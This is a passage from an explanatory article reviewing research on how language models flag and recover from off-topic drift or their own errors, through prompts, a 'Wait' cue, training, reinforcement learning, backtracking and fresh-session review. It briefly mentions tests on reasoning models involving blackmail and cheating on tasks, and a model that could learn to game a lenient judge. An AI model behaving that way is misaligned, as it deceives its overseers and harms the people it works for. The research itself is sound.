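| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Plain question | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 7.4% | 31.7% |
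| Restarted and improved | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Restarted without improving | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| Share of restarts that improved | 51% | 47% |

The instruction produced about four times as many restarts, and each was about as likely to help as before. First attempts were no better, so the instruction didn't prevent the drift. Replies that admitted a problem without improving became more than four times as common.

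The instruction can still be worthwhile. Most of the replies with a failed restart would probably have been off topic anyway, and the main drawback for the user is a longer reply. Another 11 in every 100 replies ended better than they began.

The researchers tried five other wordings of the instruction, including "Don't get distracted!" and one that named the latent and told the model to ignore it. All of them helped Llama-3.3-70B to some extent. The researchers reported results for the wording with the largest average gain across the five models, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. Smaller models gained less. They also warn that the instruction may make phrases like "let me try again" more likely without improving the model's ability to notice drift.

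Yang and colleagues tested a similar idea and found almost no benefit. They told reasoning models to spot and correct their own mistakes, then planted unhelpful passages in the models' thinking. The instruction's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 2.

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues measured right answers, so an instruction that only produced more flags would have looked useless. Their models also needed little encouragement, since 29 of the 30 failures the researchers read already contained an aha moment. And a model can follow an instruction to look for mistakes by checking its work on the wrong question. McKenzie and colleagues' instruction mentioned the topic, which gives the model a reason to compare its text with the user's message. Giving that instruction to Yang and colleagues' models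 would show whether the wording matters.

A vague flag may also give the model too little information to get back on topic. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), researchers had small language models write hints for themselves and then answer again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%. When the researchers read the hints, they found them too general, illogical or empty. "Wait, that's not right" is also too general, because it doesn't identify the problem. The flag in the egg reply is more informative because it includes the user's question, but the reply still returns to the lamp.

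### Writing "Wait" for the model

A developer can write the first word of a flag instead of asking the model for one. Tsui added "Wait" directly after the planted error in a model's reply and let the model continue. He chose the word because several reasoning models often start that way themselves. QwQ-32B did so after 73% of the school maths errors.

This table shows how often the 14 ordinary chat models reached the right answer, on average:

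| What followed the error | Trivial | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Error in the user's message instead | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. With it, some ordinary models came close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's average success rate, for example, rose from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for R1, the reasoning model built on it.

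These are recoveries, because the judge counted only right final answers. The table also shows that even with "Wait", a fifth of the school maths replies and half of the harder ones still ended with a wrong answer. The models probably couldn't correct some of the harder errors, since they also failed on 38% of them when the error was in the user's message.

Yang and colleagues added a longer cue, "But wait, let me think again", to the end of their planted passages. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect solutions and full-length misdirecting passages, but by only 2 to 13 points after the other kinds of passage. Even with the larger gains, the models reached no more than about half of their accuracy without planted text. Larger models still recovered worse from short irrelevant passages when the cue was added.

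One word nearly closed the gap in one study, while a whole sentence did much less in the other, because the models behaved differently to begin with. Ordinary chat models tend to end their turn after a short wrong answer, and "Wait" makes ending there very unlikely. Yang and colleagues' reasoning models were still in the middle of their thinking and often wrote "wait" without help, so one more made less difference.

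The kind of bad text also seems to matter. The cue helped much less with full-length irrelevant passages than with incorrect ones, although both end with a final answer. Rethinking a wrong solution to the user's problem can lead to the right one, but rethinking a passage on an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis, is less likely to.

This suggests that a cue for drift should include the question, as in "Wait, the user asked about boiling an egg". Neither study tried such a cue. In the successful replies that Yang and colleagues read, the models often made this comparison themselves, but that doesn't show that supplying it would make a model recover.

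In both studies, the researchers also placed the cue after text they knew was bad. A developer who adds "Wait" to ordinary replies doesn't know which ones need it, and the word may lead a model to abandon a good answer. Tsui's tests can't show how often this would happen, because every reply in them contained an error.

### Training on written corrections

Training could make a model write its own corrections without an inserted cue. McKenzie and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, as did Tsui. Both used *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One experiment appears to have failed, but the other appears to have succeeded.

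McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reply to their 38 questions by going off topic for two to four sentences, admitting it in one, and then giving a good answer. In one example, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into a history of Roman aqueducts before the correction.

Ordinary training on such an example would make every token in it more probable, including those about aqueducts, so the model would learn to drift. The researchers avoided this with *loss masking*, which removes the terms for chosen tokens from the *loss*, the sum that training is meant to reduce. The digression stays in the model's input, but the model learns only to write what comes after it, starting from "Wait".

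The researchers trained the model on mixtures of correction examples and normal replies, in nine proportions from 10% to 90% corrections, and collected about 1,400 steered replies for each mixture. They readjusted the steering for each mixture so that first attempts stayed equally bad. The model restarted more often when its training data contained more corrections. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat, even though the training examples contained good answers to the same 38 questions.

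Tsui took 5,306 examples of real reasoning from Mixture-of-Thoughts, one of the training sets in which he had counted many correction markers. He kept only short examples, which removed nearly all the mathematics, then tested the model on the errors he usually tests with.

| Errors | Own reply, before training | Own reply, after | User's message, before | User's message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
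| Trivial | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% |
| School maths | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% |
| Harder maths | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Some of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrows the gap without making the model better at correcting its own. If success on the user's errors had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22% instead of 9% for the trivial errors, and 44% instead of 35% for school maths. Most of the drop still came from the model correcting its own errors far more often, which it did in all three sets. Over 98% of the examples weren't about maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the answers to maths problems.

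The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. McKenzie and colleagues measured how often a restart succeeded, which stayed flat, whereas Tsui measured how often any reply ended with the right answer. By a measure closer to Tsui's, McKenzie and colleagues' training also worked, since the share of all replies that restarted and improved went up. Tsui's figures don't show whether his model's corrections became more effective or only more frequent. In both experiments, the main effect may have been that the models tried to correct themselves more often.

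McKenzie and colleagues also kept the steering on during their tests, while nothing kept pushing Tsui's model towards its planted error. The untrained Llama-3.3-70B's restarts succeeded far more often with the steering off, so a continuing push may limit how much training on corrections can help. The researchers suggest training a model while steering it, and caution that they tried only one recipe. A simpler check would be to give their trained model off-topic text with the steering off and see whether its restarts succeed.

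The examples also differed. Each invented correction goes straight from an admission to a perfect answer, while a reasoning model's text is more likely to show how the model found the problem and what it tried next, which may be more useful to learn from.

### Rewarding corrections that work

Training on written examples rewards a model for text that resembles a correction, while reinforcement learning can reward it for reaching the right answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model answers a problem and then tries again without outside feedback.

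After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts on MATH, a collection of competition problems, were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first attempts. The researchers describe this as the first significant gain of its kind. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before the training. The larger change was in how often it replaced right answers with wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

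In the same study, training a model on pairs of attempts made it nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs from a fixed collection, but worse than before at correcting its own programs. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises two problems the SCoRe researchers found with training on written examples. A model can learn to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the different ones it makes itself. It can also learn to write a good first answer and then barely revise it. With reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own current mistakes.

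McKenzie and colleagues' model had practised returning from Claude's digressions about aqueducts, not from the stranger text that steering produces. This may help explain why it didn't restart more successfully. But such a mismatch doesn't always prevent learning, since Tsui's training worked even though his examples also came from other models.

Later work has found limits to the method. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* applied reinforcement learning to ordinary models working in Korean, then showed them 100 incorrect solutions from each of two maths collections. The training hadn't produced self-correction. A reward can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already, and the researchers attribute the result to the models' weak reasoning in Korean.

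*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports a related shortage of successful corrections in models that work with images and text. It studies correction within a single reply, so it is closer to the egg example than SCoRe is. When the reward depends only on the final answer, replies that go from a wrong answer to a right one are so rare that the model has little to learn from, and prompting it to correct itself hardly makes them more common. The researchers therefore build training examples by pairing attempts.

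*MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to correct the programs they write to reproduce charts. According to the paper, only very large models could previously correct their own work on such tasks. Petrova and Vejsiu describe another method, S²R, that trains checking an answer and correcting it as separate skills. That separation would be useful for flag without recovery, where the model detects the problem but doesn't fix it.

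All of these methods were built for tasks with answers that software can check. Training a model to recover from drift would require rewarding it for returning to the question and staying there, and a judge model would probably assign that reward. McKenzie and colleagues' second judge gave high scores to replies that still contained traces of the injected topic. A model trained on such scores could learn to flag a digression and then continue a milder version of it.

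### Taking the bad text back

Another approach is to let the model discard what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), researchers trained models to produce a reset token and start again when they had begun an unsafe reply. Before the user sees the reply, software deletes everything up to and including the reset token.

After a reset, the model can still read the unsafe text while it writes the new reply, so the reset acts as a flag, which the user never sees. Replies after a reset were almost always safe, which suggests that unsafe text in a reply doesn't have to make the rest unsafe.

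Returning to a safe reply may be easier than recovering from drift, though, because the model can refuse in one familiar sentence, while recovering from drift requires answering the user's question. The result also doesn't show what would happen if the model were pushed continuously, as in the steering experiments.

Restarting the whole reply can discard good text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes that the model instead produce one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to go back. In the egg reply, a full reset would discard the correct answer of six minutes along with the digression about hens. Going back by the right number of tokens would keep the answer, provided the model could tell where the digression began.

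A model may also delete often without fixing the main problem. Diab's small models, which can erase single tokens, used at least one deletion in 93% to 97% of their continuations of web text, but the finished texts were no less repetitive. In the smaller model, the share of repeated 4-grams (runs of four words or tokens) was 0.6 percentage points higher than in a model with the same continued training but no deletions. The deletions mostly removed individual improbable tokens, which didn't stop the model from returning to the same phrases. Fewer than one in eleven of the erased tokens repeated the token before it.

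Software outside the model can also do the deleting. It can scan a reasoning model's thinking for an unwanted phrase, cut the text at that point, and have the model write the rest again. The new text is more likely to be on topic if the cut comes before the drift began. In the toy example of the egg reply, after four sentences about hens, the next sentence has only a 7% chance of being on topic, so ten new attempts from there would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one on-topic sentence. Cutting after the first answer about eggs would give each attempt a 95% chance.

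The software can also insert a sentence that the model wouldn't have written, such as a reminder of the task. In informal tests on reasoning models, having the model generate the text again mostly produced the same behaviour in different words, while inserting sentences could change the behaviour, even at random positions. Those tests concerned behaviour such as blackmail and cheating on tasks, so they only suggest what might work when a chatbot goes off topic.

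### Reviewing the text in a new session

If a model's earlier text makes it a poor critic, a fresh session should help. Song (*Cross-Context Review*, 2026) tested this with 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each.

The table gives *precision*, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and *recall*, the share of planted errors that the review found. The last column averages each review's F1 score, which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

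| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The text and the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

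A review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26) or a review that included the original request (*p* = 0.057).

The first version of the paper had claimed an advantage over all three. Song later re-examined the records and found that 92% of the problem descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could no longer confirm that the descriptions were the model's own output, so excluded the run, which had unusually low scores. The new session had also come first in only one of the three runs, not all three as the first version stated.

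Language may also explain even the remaining difference. The documents were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in a new one. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its scores, because the software that matched the problems it reported to planted errors compared their wording with Korean descriptions.

So a review probably works better in a fresh session, but the experiment doesn't show that this beats asking for one review in the same chat. Every kind of review also missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

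A reviewer who sees only the text would also have trouble spotting drift, because the sentences about hens are accurate and clearly written, and only the question about boiling an egg makes them off topic. A fresh review for drift would have to include the user's question, a setup that resembles Song's third condition. That condition did somewhat worse than the first, but the errors in it were mistakes in the text, and seeing the request may have been little help in finding them.

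### What a user can do

Users can't switch off a latent or add a reset token, but they can control much of the text the model reads. An off-topic reply normally stays in the conversation and can influence later replies. Starting a new chat removes it. Many chatbots also let users edit an earlier message and get a new reply from that point, which removes the off-topic reply but keeps the conversation before it.

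Starting a new chat should work well if the drift began with an unlucky random choice. The deletion experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* supports this, although it concerned wrong answers rather than drift. A new chat won't help if the model itself is the cause. People who ask for a seahorse emoji again may get another string of fish and unicorns. Changing the question can help more, for instance by asking whether the emoji exists rather than asking to see it.

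A user who wants to stay in the same chat can copy the faulty passage into a new message and say what is wrong with it. Tsui's results suggest why this could help, because models corrected planted errors much more often when the errors were in the user's message. But even there, the models recognised few of the errors they had made on their own, so naming the problem ("this is about hens, and I asked about eggs") is better than asking whether anything is wrong. Neither approach is certain to work. When a user complained clearly to Golden Gate Claude about the bridge, the next reply still praised the bridge's beauty.

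For a long request, the user could also add McKenzie and colleagues' instruction to the prompt. They tested it only on models they were steering off topic, so its benefit in ordinary use is unknown.

### False alarms, longer replies and lost text

Where flags appear matters more when a remedy produces more of them. Suppose an instruction raises the share of drifting replies with a flag from 25% to 60%, but also causes a flag in 1% of on-topic replies. In the sample of 10,000, there would be 120 flags in drifting replies and 98 in on-topic ones. McKenzie and colleagues' unsteered baseline used the plain questions, so it doesn't show how many false flags their instruction would cause.

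When a model wrongly flags its own answer, it may only add a sentence, or it may replace a good answer with a bad one. Before SCoRe training, asking the model for a second attempt lowered its accuracy on the MATH benchmark. A developer who wants more flags should therefore also measure how often the model abandons right answers.

Checking also takes time and money. The reasoning models in Kang and colleagues' study wrote a great deal after their first answer for a small gain in accuracy. Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session, but someone then has to check what it finds. The reviews reported an average of 4.5 problems per text, of which 3.1 matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real faults that nobody had planted, but the reader would have to check them all.

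Stopping or deleting can remove good text as well as bad. Stopping generation early made Spataru and colleagues' biographies more accurate but lost most of their correct facts. Starting a new chat loses any preferences or background that the user explained in the old one. Changing the model itself can also have side effects. Lazaridis and colleagues' edits to reduce repetition led to endless attempts at self-correction, which are closer than the original loops to admitting a problem and then failing to recover from it.

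The best remedy also depends on how much of the reply was worth keeping. The egg reply answered the question in its first sentence, so deleting everything after that would fix it. The reply about probability and body positions had nothing worth keeping before the flag, so the user would lose nothing if the chatbot started over.
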